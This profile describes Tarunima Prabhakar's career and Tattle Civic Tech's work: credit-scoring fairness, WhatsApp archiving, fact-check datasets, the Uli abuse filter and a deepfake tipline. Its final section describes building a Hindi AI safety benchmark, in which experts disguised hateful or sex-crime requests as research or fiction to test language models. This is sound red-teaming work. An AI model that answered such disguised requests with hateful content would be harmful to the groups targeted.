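# Tarunima Prabhakar, co-founder of Tattle Civic Tech: career, work and public record

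## Who is Tarunima Prabhakar, and what came before Tattle?

Tarunima Prabhakar is an Indian technology and policy researcher. She and the technologist Denny George founded Tattle Civic Technologies, an Indian company that builds open tools and datasets on harmful and inaccurate content. UNICEF Venture Fund's *Tattle Civic Technologies* gives 2019 as the founding year. Tattle works in civic tech, which is technology built to serve the public rather than mainly for profit. Prabhakar is also an associate research fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to her staff profile there, *Tarunima Prabhakar*.

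The founders wrote in Tattle's *Shubharambh* (2019) that they started from the spread of rumours on WhatsApp, an encrypted chat app. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipients' phones hold the keys to unscramble it, so WhatsApp's servers pass along data that the company cannot read. A company that runs an open social network can remove a false post for everybody by deleting it from its own servers. When people forward a video on WhatsApp, separate copies end up on thousands of phones. WhatsApp has no central copy to delete and cannot search private chats to find the others, though it can ban accounts, limit forwarding and look at messages that recipients report.

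Researchers face the same obstacle, which is why most had studied only public WhatsApp groups, according to Nieman Lab's *Here’s how researchers got inside 1,400 private WhatsApp groups* (2019). The team in that article gained access to the private groups by joining them. Tattle's *Considerations in Archiving Content from Encrypted Messaging Apps* describes how fact-checking organisations, which test circulating claims against evidence and publish the results, also run helplines to which users can send doubtful messages.

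### Education and development work

Little is public about Prabhakar's education. *Tarunima Prabhakar*, a profile by the British open-technology organisation OpenUK, mentions "a background in computer science and public policy" but gives no degree, university or year. The phrase could mean two degrees, or one degree and some years of practice. Her profiles at the Carnegie Endowment and OpenForum Europe do not clarify which.

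Her early working life is almost as thinly documented. She worked in ICTD (information and communication technologies for development), which uses computing to address poverty and exclusion, and in what her biographies call data-driven development. Carnegie Endowment's *Tarunima Prabhakar*, a career summary, places these projects with non-profits and technology companies in Asia and the United States, but names no employer, project or date. OpenForum Europe's *Tarunima Prabhakar*, a speaker biography written for a 2024 symposium, suggests that the development projects came first, followed by research on credit scoring and then Tattle. It places the credit scoring research "in another life" and the development projects "in yet another life".

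### Berkeley and Carnegie India

Prabhakar's credit research began in earnest with a fellowship at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. She studied how machine learning and predictive analytics were changing access to credit in India, according to CashlessConsumer's event page for *A New Era for Credit Scoring*. Her biographies don't give dates for the fellowship, but it overlapped with her work on Tattle. *Data Collection and Management at Tattle* (Shah, George and Prabhakar, 2019) describes Tattle's archive of WhatsApp messages, and its title page lists Prabhakar as a research associate at the Berkeley centre and her two co-authors under Tattle's name.

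Prabhakar's report on digital lending, *A New Era for Credit Scoring*, came out of the Berkeley work and shared its title with the event. It examines a trade-off in apps that make small loans over the phone, which had widened access to credit for Indians on low incomes by using personal data, including age, location and contacts, to judge whether borrowers were willing and able to repay. Prabhakar presented the report to CashlessConsumer, an Indian consumer collective focused on digital payments, at a session meant for engineers, bankers, academics and journalists.

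Prabhakar later became a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. She continued to work on the same subject there, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as machine learning and predictive analytics, "loosely called AI", in access to credit and other essential services. It now lists her as a former scholar, again without dates. She was probably there by September 2020, when *Recovery, Resilience, and Adaptation* (Bansal, Burman and colleagues, 2020) set out Carnegie India's programme for the Indian economy after the pandemic. Prabhakar is one of its six authors. Among other things, the paper recommends that India invest in digital infrastructure and give people better ways of pursuing grievances, so that they will trust digital services. These recommendations are close to her own interests, but the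 six present the text as a shared "house view", so no particular passage should be credited to her.

### Financial inclusion as a test of fairness

Prabhakar's most developed theoretical work from these years is a nine-page paper written with Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley. It responds to a practical problem in lending. Banks normally score applicants on past borrowing, so a person who has never borrowed from a bank has no record to score. In India, people with no credit history made almost a quarter of each month's loan enquiries, according to figures from the credit-scoring company TransUnion CIBIL reported by BusinessWorld.

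Lending apps use other evidence, such as digital payments, social media activity, calling patterns and the number of contacts, which they collect after the applicant installs the app and gives it access to the phone. A model fitted to the records of earlier borrowers then estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, which helps decide whether the loan is approved and on what terms. One Indian app, EarlySalary, collected text and browsing history along with information from Facebook and LinkedIn. The scoring firm CreditVidya claimed to use more than 10,000 data points. TransUnion CIBIL instead matched applicants without a credit history to people who had one and whose data were comparable. Most of the apps connect borrowers with lending institutions rather than lending their own money.

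In *Financial Inclusion as a Fairness Criterion in Credit Risk Assessment*, Prabhakar and Weber (2020) argue that the usual ways of judging whether such a system is fair rest on an unstated assumption that the borrower is already in a formal credit market. These methods come from rich countries where algorithms already make nearly all lending decisions. Some researchers there compare a new model with the older statistical model it would replace, counting the loans each one approves, and at what price, for each group protected by discrimination law. Others examine what consumer protection law permits an algorithm to do.

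In India that assumption often fails. A person whom the bank turns away may go to an informal lender, a trade Prabhakar and Weber call "notorious for predatory lending". They therefore want the new models compared with the moneylender as well as with older models. The extra comparison can change the verdict. Suppose an app approves fewer women than men. The app is a step backwards from a bank model that treated the two alike. But if the bank model rejected all these applicants because they had no credit history, and all of them were borrowing from moneylenders, the app may leave women better off than before, though men gain more. Prabhakar and Weber still count bias against protected groups and add the informal market as a further baseline.

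Comparing the apps only with predatory lenders would be a generous standard, since almost any lender looks good beside a predatory one. The framework also accounts for the information a borrower must hand over to get the formal loan, such as location history and the phone numbers of friends and relatives. Prabhakar and Weber treat this as a disadvantage of participating. They use decision theory, which compares options by the value and probability of their outcomes, to weigh it against the benefit of credit.

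A small example shows how such a calculation can run. The notation and all the numbers are illustrative and are not Prabhakar and Weber's. Let *M* be the cost of a loan from the moneylender, *F* the cost of the same loan through the app, *p* the chance that the app approves the applicant, and *c* the value that the applicant places on the data. A rejected applicant has already given up the data and goes back to the moneylender. Applying is then worthwhile when

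*p* × (*M* − *F*) > *c*

A loan of 10,000 rupees might cost 3,000 rupees in interest and charges from a moneylender and 1,000 through an app, so approval on the app would save the borrower 2,000. A man with a 60% chance of approval can expect to save 1,200 rupees. If he values his data at 500, he comes out 700 ahead. A woman with a 30% chance can expect to save 600, which leaves her 100 ahead if she values her data the same. His chance of approval is twice hers, but his net benefit is seven times hers, because both give up the same data whether or not the lender approves them. If the woman values her data at 700 rupees, she is better off not applying. A fairness test based on the lender's approval figures would then miss her, because those figures include only applicants.

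### Testing the argument

The lower approval rate for women in that example reflects a concern that Prabhakar raised in the BusinessWorld article. She argued that an algorithm that rewards a large number of phone contacts would probably favour men, because Indian men move about more freely and so know more people. She also objected that borrowers had almost no way to learn how lenders reached a score, and wanted lenders to explain rejections. She thought that without strong monitoring, the apps could be as arbitrary as the informal lenders they were supposed to improve on.

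More recent evidence suggests that the prediction about women is less general than it sounds. In *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, Singhal and ElShazly (2026) examined borrower records from Eshandi, a lender in Zambia that scores people on their mobile money transactions. Women there scored slightly higher than men and were more likely to receive repeat loans. The two findings are compatible because a count of contacts measures social freedom, while a payment record measures how somebody handles money. The choice of data may therefore matter more than the use of an algorithm. Singhal and ElShazly also found that most gains for women were incidental, since only 12% of the firms they mapped mentioned women in their public material.

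A study by the economist Sumit Agarwal and six co-authors offers better evidence on whether borrowers mind giving up their data. It used a natural experiment: in 2019 Google barred Android lending apps from reading contacts, call logs and text-message metadata. UCLA Anderson Review's research brief *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers* summarises the study. The economists used more than 200,000 applications to one large Indian lender from 2017 to 2022 to compare Android users with iPhone users, whom the rule did not affect. Applications from Android users rose by about 26%, while those from iPhone users did not change significantly. The economists estimated that borrowers valued the added privacy at between 20.8% and 36.3% of a month's income.

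That strongly supports including *c* in the sum. But the same study found that the lender's approvals fell by 16 to 18 percentage points once it had less data. The lender had become more selective, and default rates on approved loans barely changed. The people it turned away were disproportionately young, poor, new to borrowing or from marginalised communities. In the notation above, *p* depends on how much data the applicant gives up, so a rule that lowers *c* also lowers *p*. A rejected applicant may lose more than that one cheap loan, since a first loan from such a lender raised the chance of getting any formal credit over the next four years by an estimated 13.7 percentage points. Agarwal and his co-authors still found that the privacy rule gave consumers a small net gain, between 0.23% and 0.60% of consumer surplus. The study covers a single lender, and its valuation of privacy combines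 privacy in the ordinary sense with relief from a particular threat, since a lender that holds a borrower's contacts can call them.

Lenders did call them. The Center for Financial Inclusion commentary *It Is the Best of Times and the Worst of Times* describes Indian apps that sought far more access than they needed and used the data to "debt shame" people who paid late. This harm comes only after the loan, and only to some borrowers. If approved borrowers in the illustrative example have a one-in-ten chance of falling behind and suffering harassment that does 5,000 rupees' worth of harm, the expected harm is 500 rupees per approved loan. The man's net benefit then falls from 700 to 400 rupees, and the woman's from 100 to minus 50.

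A borrower can only act on that if she knows the odds, and Prabhakar doubted that borrowers did. She said in an interview for *Indian lending apps force tough choice* (Chandran, 2021) that people struggle to grasp everything that may follow from handing over their data, and that meaningful consent was a particular worry.

Consent is harder still when the borrower badly needs money. Chandran also spoke to a 27-year-old in Telangana who had lost a housekeeping job in the coronavirus lockdown, fell behind on the rent and accepted an instant offer of 3,000 rupees. Within weeks he was pawning family jewellery to meet costs that reached 400,000 rupees, and agents were calling him, by his account, at least 1,000 times a day. For someone facing eviction, going without the loan is so harmful that the inequality holds for nearly any value of *c*. Under the framework, applying is the better choice,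 perhaps rightly, but it would remain so if the lender asked for twice as much data. The worse the alternative, the more an app can take and still count as an improvement. A framework that measures only the borrower's net gain can't distinguish a fair bargain from an exploitative one that is still better than going to a moneylender. That requires someone to set a limit on what lenders may demand, as Google did in 2019.

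The calculation leaves out the borrower's phone contacts, who bear some of the harm when a collector calls, though nobody asked for their consent. One could add their losses to *c*, but the borrower makes the decision and has no particular reason to count them.

Prabhakar's comments to Chandran suggest that she did not think individual choice was enough. Rapid financial inclusion, consumer protection and data security often conflict, she said, and lending apps need strong institutions around them. At the time, January 2021, India's central bank did not oversee the intermediaries that ran most of the apps and had only just formed a working group on the subject. By 2026, digital lending in India came under the central bank's 2025 directions on credit facilities and responsible business conduct, which Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas & Co.'s *Data and Digital Credit* (2026) lists. By then, among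 the 448 alternative-scoring firms that Singhal and ElShazly mapped worldwide, payment and other transaction records had become the most common input, and fully automated models remained rare.

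## How did Tattle begin, and what is Prabhakar's role there?

Tattle began in response to rumours on WhatsApp, which led its founders to ask how to improve "the health of online conversations in India", according to Tattle's first blog post, from June 2019. Over the previous year they had got to know researchers, fact-checkers, journalists and civic technologists who already worked on the problem. They came to think it extended beyond WhatsApp, since Indians use many platforms and a rumour can turn up in any conversation. In April 2019 the project won a grant from the AI and News Open Challenge to expand its work.

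Work on Tattle began around the middle of 2018, with a year of exploration before June 2019. UNICEF Venture Fund gives 2019 as the founding year. Tattle's *Annual Report* calls the twelve months from March 2024 the organisation's sixth year, so Tattle counts from March 2019, just before the grant. Both 2018 and 2019 can be right, because the earlier months were probably exploration before Tattle became an organisation.

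The 2019 post also set out five values: openness, accessibility, sustainability, humility and curiosity. Openness had the most immediate effect, leading Tattle to release all its software under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code as long as they pass on the same freedoms. Accessibility meant working across India's languages and ways of learning, and sustainability meant planning for each project's upkeep from the start. Humility and curiosity were about how the founders themselves should act, above all by listening to users before building anything for them. The founders expected to fall short of these values "more than once" and asked readers to tell them when they did. Openness and sustainability soon proved difficult, because private messages are hard to handle openly and video is expensive to keep.

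### Prabhakar and George

OpenForum Europe and OpenUK both describe Prabhakar as Tattle's co-founder and research lead, while the Carnegie Endowment profile says she leads Tattle as a whole. According to her OpenForum Europe biography, most of her job is keeping Tattle organised enough for other people to work well, which makes her "the Tattle house-elf". She occasionally works with the data Tattle collects, and writes even less often.

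Denny George's work has been more technical. Tattle's 2019 conference paper lists him as design technologist, and he applied to register the software Feluda with the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology against a common standard. According to Tattle's timeline, he and a colleague built safety filters for charities' chatbots in late 2025. His role overlaps with Prabhakar's, though, as they have also written research together. The 2024–25 annual report names nine other people who worked across the organisation, including developers, a legal counsel and operations staff, so a good deal of Tattle's output is theirs.

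### Building an archive of chat messages

Tattle's first large project was an open, searchable archive of what people were sending on chat apps. Prabhakar (2023), in *Reflecting on the Need and Apparent Futility of Archiving*, gives an example of how such an archive could be useful. The same photograph of a soldier asleep in a snowy trench circulated as a picture from Ukraine in 2014 and from Siachen, a glacier in the Himalayas, in 2017. A fact-checker who can find the earlier use can debunk the later one in minutes. Researchers could use the archive to learn how quickly messages travel and whether old videos reappear in new forms.

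Rumours on WhatsApp had set off lynchings in India, and Prabhakar wanted to surface viral content as early as possible. On Tattle's blog in July 2019, she called the resulting method a "greedy approach", meaning that Tattle gathered as much content as it could and sorted it afterwards.

Shah and colleagues describe three ways of collecting messages. People could contribute them through an Android app. Tattle also joined public WhatsApp groups and decrypted the message database stored on its own phone, a method earlier researchers had developed. The third method used Android's accessibility service, which helps people with disabilities operate a phone. The service lets a program read the screen and imitate taps and swipes, so Tattle could open a group and forward each new message to its server automatically. The same program could easily be used for surveillance, and Tattle did not release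 it, despite its commitment to openness.

Once a message arrived, Tattle's software computed a fingerprint for it, which is a list of numbers that represents its content. For an image, the numbers came from a neural network already trained to recognise objects. For a text, the software took the numerical representation of each word and averaged them. Many images on WhatsApp contain writing, so in those cases a Google service extracted the text and the software joined the two fingerprints end to end. To compare a query *x* with a stored item *y*, the search service measured the distance between their fingerprints:

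*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²]

An identical copy has a distance of zero, a cropped or filtered copy should have a small one, and an unrelated picture should have a large one. Comparing a query with every item would be slow, so the service found close matches without checking them all.

One weakness of the method is that an average ignores word order, so "the police attacked the crowd" and "the crowd attacked the police" get the same fingerprint despite their opposite meanings. Another is that when the fingerprints of image and text are joined, a new caption increases the distance even if the photograph is the same. The method is still usable if a person reviews the results, and in 2019 the team was already experimenting with a replacement for the averages.

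Tattle also collected data from fact-checking sites. In March 2020 it released a test version of Khoj, which Tattle describes as a reverse image search engine for finding fact-checking articles. Someone who receives a doubtful picture can search with that picture to see whether a journalist has already investigated it.

These search methods developed into Feluda, the software behind much of Tattle's later work. Tattle describes it as a configurable engine for analysing text, images, audio and video in many languages. Components called operators each handle a separate part of the analysis, and users combine the ones that suit their material. A newsroom might use Feluda to search for a particular image, and a researcher might use it to group thousands of similar videos. Feluda itself does not collect or store content. Tattle used it to study messages about relief work in public WhatsApp groups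 during India's second wave of Covid-19. Since December 2024, developers have been able to install the operators as separate Python packages.

Outside researchers also used the data. Tattle's list of these uses includes *Misinformation as a Window into Prejudice*, a 2020 study of Covid-19 and the information environment in India by Syeda Zainab Akbar, Joyojeet Pal and three colleagues.

The archive proved harder to sustain. Prabhakar wrote in a 2023 essay that a few months of trending images and videos filled two terabytes, and that the bills rose as storage grew. She also questioned whether people want strangers to preserve what they post, and whether an archive prolongs the life of hateful material. She still defended the attempt, arguing that failed experiments are the only way to find an approach that works.

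### Choosing what to check

Fact-checkers receive far more material than they can investigate, and most earlier research on choosing what to check first dealt with speeches and news articles in English. For *Check Mate*, Prabhakar, Gupta and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of posts that ordinary people share in Hindi, where a claim may depend on a video and its caption together. Prabhakar was the first of four authors, all from Tattle, and George was the last. They presented the paper in 2021 at ICWSM, a conference on social media research.

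The posts came from ShareChat, an Indian social network with over 60 million monthly users at the time. They were public posts that nobody had submitted for checking. The team scraped Hindi posts on health, the coronavirus, and politics and news every day from 21 March to 4 August 2020. It collected more than 200,000 unique items and drew a random sample from them.

Two researchers began by describing 600 posts loosely and another 300 in detail, without fixed categories. They found sixteen kinds of verifiable post, such as quotations attributed to well-known people and figures for Covid deaths. From these they derived five attributes for annotators to label: the apparent source, the type of factual claim, the style of any video, the content of any unedited image, and whether the post was a culturally relevant meme.

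Four annotators then worked in two pairs, each with its own set of 200 posts. Both members of a pair labelled their set independently, to test whether the definitions were clear, and each annotator then labelled 450 more posts alone. In all, 400 posts had two sets of labels and 1,800 had one. Of these 2,200 posts, 1,354 were mainly images, 659 videos and 187 text. The table gives some of the agreement scores, where 1 means perfect agreement.

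| What the annotators judged | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the post lacks a factual claim | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Style of video | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Apparent source | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Whether it makes a statistical claim | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Whether it describes a real event, place or notable person | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The annotators could reliably tell whether a post made a factual claim, but often disagreed about what kind of claim it was. A model trained on these labels might do well at discarding good-morning greetings and other posts with nothing to check, but ranking the rest by urgency would be harder. A post's apparent source ought to help with ranking, since people are more likely to believe a government circular than an anonymous message, but most posts showed no source beyond the user who had shared them. All four annotators worked at Tattle and knew the subject, so people without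 that background might agree less. *Check Mate* provides training data and a set of categories, but not a model.

### Research inside closed groups

Anyone with the link could open a ShareChat post, so the team treated the posts as public and removed the original addresses before sharing them. WhatsApp groups are more difficult, because researchers usually have to join them and the other members may not expect an observer. Researchers who announce themselves may lose access. In her 2019 blog post, Prabhakar mentioned one team that declared its purpose in every public group it joined and was removed from some of them. Another team stayed silent but kept part of its data private.

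At that time Tattle also joined public groups without declaring its intent. Prabhakar provisionally assumed that administrators who advertise a group want people to find it, and she promised to revisit this. The assumption is reasonable for administrators but weaker for members, who may have joined to see job advertisements and never considered that someone might archive their messages. WhatsApp accounts are also tied to phone numbers, which can identify people.

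Connie Moon Sehat and Aleksei Kaminski were working on the same problem, with elections in mind. They circulated a draft in September 2020, before Prabhakar joined them as an author. Lam (2020) summarized that draft, which reviewed four approaches: voluntary contributions, focused partnerships, joining groups openly and joining them without identification. Voluntary contributions are the least intrusive but show only what people choose to send. Joining without identification gives a fuller picture, but without consent.

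The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, published the finished paper, *Ethical Approaches to Closed Messaging Research* (Sehat, Prabhakar and Kaminski, 2021). The paper compares case studies of earlier research and treats ethics as a series of design decisions. Tattle later turned these decisions into a five-stage checklist, *Responsible Data Collection and Sharing from Closed Messaging Apps*, for researchers to work through before they collect any data. A single rule, such as "always announce yourself", would rule out some studies altogether and would not cover what researchers may do with the messages afterwards, though it would be simpler.

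Tattle also changed its own practice. *Whatsapp Archiver*, the guidance for its current collection code, says that Tattle registers all its phone numbers in its own name, calls the account "Tattle Civic Tech" and states the archiving purpose in the profile. Members who check the profile can now find out who is collecting their messages.

### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

Tattle's most visible work on misinformation since then has been as technical partner to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which runs a WhatsApp tipline where people can voluntarily send suspicious audio and video clips. The journalist Pamposh Raina heads the unit, which is part of the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian group that includes fact-checking organisations. Tattle's team had two months to build the tipline and a dashboard on which several experts can analyse the same clip. It used Feluda to search for and group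 similar items. The service opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in India's general election.

Raina, in *Year of elections* (2024), sets out what happens to a clip:

1. The sender forwards it to the tipline, where a bot guides them through the process.
2. The unit's staff review it and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools.
3. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit sends the clip to outside forensic and detection specialists.
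4. The unit writes a report based on their analysis, publishes it on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the clip.

The unit decides whether a clip is synthetic and leaves its partners, twelve media organisations in 2024, to judge whether its claim is true. The two questions can have different answers. The photograph of the sleeping soldier was genuine but its captions were false, and a politician might openly use an AI voice to say something accurate.

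Requiring three tools to agree protects the specialists from false alarms but misses some fakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the unit runs five tools whose errors are independent. If each wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, three or more will flag the same genuine clip less than 1% of the time. If each detects 60% of fakes, the rule catches about 68% of them. But if background noise cuts each tool's detection rate to 30%, the rule catches only about 16%. Raina reports that tools struggled with AI speech mixed with noise or music, and that synthetic audio tracks were more common than full deepfakes during the election. The staff's own review may catch some of what the tools miss.

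By August 2024 the unit had received and reviewed "hundreds" of unique audio and video files. Tattle reports that more than 10,000 people had used the chatbot by February 2025, though many of them may have sent the same clip or none. The tipline started with four languages and had seven by December 2024. After the unit passed on cases to ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, the company banned a number of users.

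Tattle still lists the unit among its current projects. In March 2026, it announced in *What is the DAU* that it had organised and documented the unit's data for public release, after interviewing people who might use it. Some labels will remain uncertain because the detection tools sometimes gave conflicting results.

### Who pays for the work

Grants paid for much of Tattle's early work. After the AI and News award, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund partly supported *Check Mate*. In 2022, a programme at the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, gave money for Viral Spiral, a multiplayer card game about misinformation that Tattle tested with college students. Mozilla has backed Uli, Tattle's tool against online abuse.

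By 2024–25, Tattle had come to rely mainly on technical consulting, which earned it about 11.4 million rupees (roughly $133,000) that year, or 93% of the revenue in its annual report. The only grant it recorded was $10,000 from the Numun Fund. Consulting income makes Tattle less dependent on grants, but client work may take up time that the founders would rather spend on their own projects.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit has a separate backer, Meta, whose support the unit credits on its homepage, *Who are we?*. Meta owns WhatsApp and announced the tipline in February 2024, so it is helping to pay for the response to rumours that spread on its own app. Outsiders have some check on this arrangement because Tattle published the source code. They can inspect how the system handles a clip, but not how the unit chooses its cases.

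## What has Prabhakar done on online abuse and AI safety in Indian languages?

In 2021 Tattle began working on online gender-based violence, meaning abuse, threats or harassment that targets people because of their gender or sexuality. Tattle and the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, started building Uli, an open-source browser plugin named after the Tamil word for chisel. Tattle lists Prabhakar in Uli's current team with George and Aditi Aggarwal. She is the last author of the paper on Uli's dataset and the contact for questions about it.

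### Hiding abuse from the person it targets

Uli is a plugin that covers up slurs on the social media pages its users read. Mozilla Foundation's *A community based tool to block hateful content on social media* describes how users can also archive abusive tweets, ask people in their networks to report a post together, and add slurs to a shared list. Tattle tested an early version with a closed group in February 2022 and released the plugin to the public that July. Since January 2025, users have also been able to browse all community suggestions and download the approved ones, according to Tattle's timeline.

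The design grew out of interviews and group discussions between July and October 2021 with more than thirty activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) report in *The Uli Dataset* that participants wanted a tool to catch abuse that platforms left up because it broke no rule. Language was also an obstacle, because software that detects abuse learns from labelled examples, and few existed outside English and a handful of other languages.

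The activists were not worried that Uli might hide too much. When Uli makes a mistake, only the person who chose to install it misses a harmless word. The same mistake by a platform's own filter would be more worrying, because it can silence a speaker for everyone. The drawback of Uli is that everyone else, including a woman's colleagues, can still read the abuse it hides from her.

In 2026 Tattle began redesigning Uli's website and community platform. The plugins, extensions and slur lists were on separate pages, and some were hard to find. The redesign, which Tattle describes as work in progress, is meant to put everything in one place and make Uli easier to use on phones. Tattle has also run two-hour workshops on abusive language, which reached more than 500 people in schools, colleges and other organisations over six months.

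### How the team built the Uli dataset

Hiding listed slurs is simple, but much abuse contains no slur. To train software to recognise such abuse, the team needed people to label examples, a process called annotation. It chose to make a participatory dataset, in which the people affected by a problem help decide the categories and how to apply them.

The team collected about 1.3 million public tweets from 2018 to 2021 in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, which some of the activists considered distinct enough to treat as a separate language. It searched for slurs supplied by the activists, tweets by known abusers and replies to influential women. Most of the tweets were still harmless, so a random sample would have given the annotators little abuse to label. The team therefore scored each tweet with existing abuse-detection models and averaged the scores. For English and Hindi, it divided the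 tweets into ten bands by score and drew between 400 and 1,000 from each, for a total of 8,000 per language. Tamil had too few tweets for ten bands, so the team used two.

Sixteen annotators stayed to the end, six for Hindi and five each for English and Tamil. They were activists and researchers who identified as women or as LGBTQIA+, and most had faced online abuse or worked with people who had. Tattle paid them per post, and all but one, who asked for anonymity, are co-authors of the paper. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on labels from feminist activists outperformed those trained on labels from amateurs.

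In practice sessions, pairs of annotators labelled the same hundred posts and discussed their differences. Some had misread the guidelines. Others had imagined different situations, because the team had removed user names and nobody could see whom a post addressed. The team responded by splitting its question about gendered abuse in two, which left three questions for each post:

- Is it gendered abuse when it is *not* directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
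- Is it gendered abuse when it *is* directed at such a person?
- Is its language explicit or aggressive?

An invented example is the post "Go home, nobody wants your views on politics." It doesn't mention gender, so the answer to the first question is no. Sent to a woman, it echoes the old idea that her place is at home, so an annotator could well answer yes to the second. It contains no slur or threat, so the answer to the third is probably no. If the post instead read "Women should go home and leave politics alone", the answer to the first question would be yes.

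The finished dataset has 7,638 posts in English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil. Arora and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagreed with how often they would have done so by chance:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If two annotators each answered yes to 30% of posts at random, they would disagree 42% of the time. If they actually disagree 30% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.42, or about 0.29, even though they agree on 70% of posts.

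The team also trained two language models on posts labelled by one annotator and tested them on posts labelled by several, taking the majority label as correct. XLM-T, which its developers had already trained on Twitter data, performed better. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that it flags.

| Language | Question | Agreement (alpha) | XLM-T (F1) |
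|---|---|---|---|
| English | Abuse when not directed | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| English | Abuse when directed | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| English | Explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | Abuse when not directed | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | Abuse when directed | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | Explicit or aggressive | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Tamil | Abuse when not directed | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | Abuse when directed | 0.41 | 0.85 |
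| Tamil | Explicit or aggressive | 0.72 | 0.90 |

These scores come from a collection that the team deliberately filled with abuse. Where abuse is rarer, more of the posts a filter hides are harmless. For example, if a filter catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, 84% of the posts it hides are abusive when 40% of all posts are. On an ordinary feed where 2% of posts are abusive, only 14% of the hidden posts are. Uli's users may accept that, given what the activists said about hiding too much, but a platform that deleted posts on the same basis could not.

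### When the annotators disagree

In all three languages, agreement was lowest on whether a post was abuse when directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality. The team had specified the target to clarify the context, but this evidently did not clarify it enough. A critic might say that if people who know this abuse well cannot agree on what it is, a model trained on their answers has nothing reliable to learn.

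Arora and colleagues reply that they expected disagreement because the judgement is subjective. They published each annotator's answers instead of a single label per post, and they want to find ways of training models that preserve the differences. This is reasonable, because a Dalit woman, from one of the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy, may recognise a caste insult that two other annotators miss, and a majority vote would record the post as harmless. But only about a fifth of the posts have more than one annotator, so for the rest the dataset can't show whether others would agree.

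Some of the disagreement also seems to come from confusion. A post that demeans all women is still abusive when sent to one woman, so annotators should almost never answer yes to the first question and no to the second. One English annotator did so for 4 posts and gave the reverse answers for 547, while one Hindi annotator did so for 412 and gave the reverse answers for 600. When an error sent some posts to the same annotators again, they labelled five of them differently. The paper's final list of questions may not help later users, because it appears to swap the explanations of the first two.

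The team could not tell why Tamil speakers agreed more than the others. Differences in the posts, in how each group read the guidelines or in the mix of backgrounds in each group could all explain it. The team also doubted that the method could be extended to ten languages, since each language needs speakers on the core team and months of paid expert work.

In 2023, Tattle offered the data to other researchers through a shared task, a competition in which teams build models for the same problem, at ICON, an Indian conference on language processing. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), which Prabhakar co-wrote with three others, reports that nine teams registered and two submitted. The winning team's best F1 score for detecting gendered abuse was 0.616, and the other team scored 0.228. The winning team's score fell to 0.572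 when it added outside datasets on abusive language, possibly because those datasets define abuse differently. Both teams used older kinds of neural network than XLM-T, so better scores are probably possible with the same data.

The chatbot filters that George built for charities with a colleague named Kritika also target slurs. They remove personal information and reduce assumptions about gender, and they follow a framework that George and Kritika developed with Aggarwal.

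### Writing Hindi prompts for MLCommons

In 2024 Tattle applied the participatory method to language models. MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared tests for AI, was preparing a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The benchmark sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and uses other models to flag answers that break its grading rules. The result depends heavily on the prompts. For example, a model could refuse every request for an insult in a set translated from American English and still produce insults about caste.

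MLCommons knew that its main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of India. It invited proposals, received more than 20 and chose Tattle to write 2,000 Hindi prompts, half on hate and half on sex-related crimes. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) lists Prabhakar as one of seven people on the project team, with George and another engineer in support, but does not specify what each person did.

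The team recruited 24 experts, all native or fluent Hindi speakers, including journalists, fact-checkers, social workers, psychologists and activists. Some belonged to communities that often face hate, and others had worked with survivors or perpetrators. Most already knew Tattle, and at least four had annotated the Uli dataset. This brought experience, but it also meant people from the same network shaped both projects. Participants asked for more trans and queer members in future.

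Tattle had picked hate as the first subject, and the experts voted for sex-related crimes as the second. The experts met online six times between 18 September and 15 October 2024, working in groups of six to eight. They first wrote prompts that were openly hateful or might draw a hateful answer, then tried to disguise their intent, for instance by presenting a request as research or creative writing. A translator put the prompts into Hindi script, and the team checked whether each one fitted the subject.

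The experts wrote 852 of the prompts in full, about 42% of the final set, although Tattle (2024) announced that they had created the prompts. The team produced most of the others from stereotypes and sentence templates, many of which the experts supplied. A template with a gap for a group's name can yield dozens of prompts that all test much the same thing. For 100 of the prompts on sex-related crimes, the team used Meta's Llama 3.1 to write the whole text or a template. The team found the model useful for inventing characters but had to rework its output heavily to make it sound like real Hindi.

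The experts' knowledge made the most difference where MLCommons' rules did not fit India. The rules treated factual answers about a crime as safe, yet Indian law forbids anyone to identify a rape victim or reveal the sex of a foetus. Because correct answers could do serious harm in these cases, the experts included prompts that asked for such facts. Indian law did not cover every harm either, since it does not treat marital rape as an offence, so Tattle told the experts to include any act they believed was or should be a crime. This captures more harm, but it makes the limits of the category depend on which experts take part.

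MLCommons wanted prompts written from the perspective of users with different levels of skill at misusing a model, but the experts found it more natural to think as victims or perpetrators. They struggled to write sophisticated prompts about gang rape and trafficking. The subject was distressing, especially because the last three workshops took place within twelve days. Tattle paid for psychological support, but did not have the time or money for experts to review one another's prompts.

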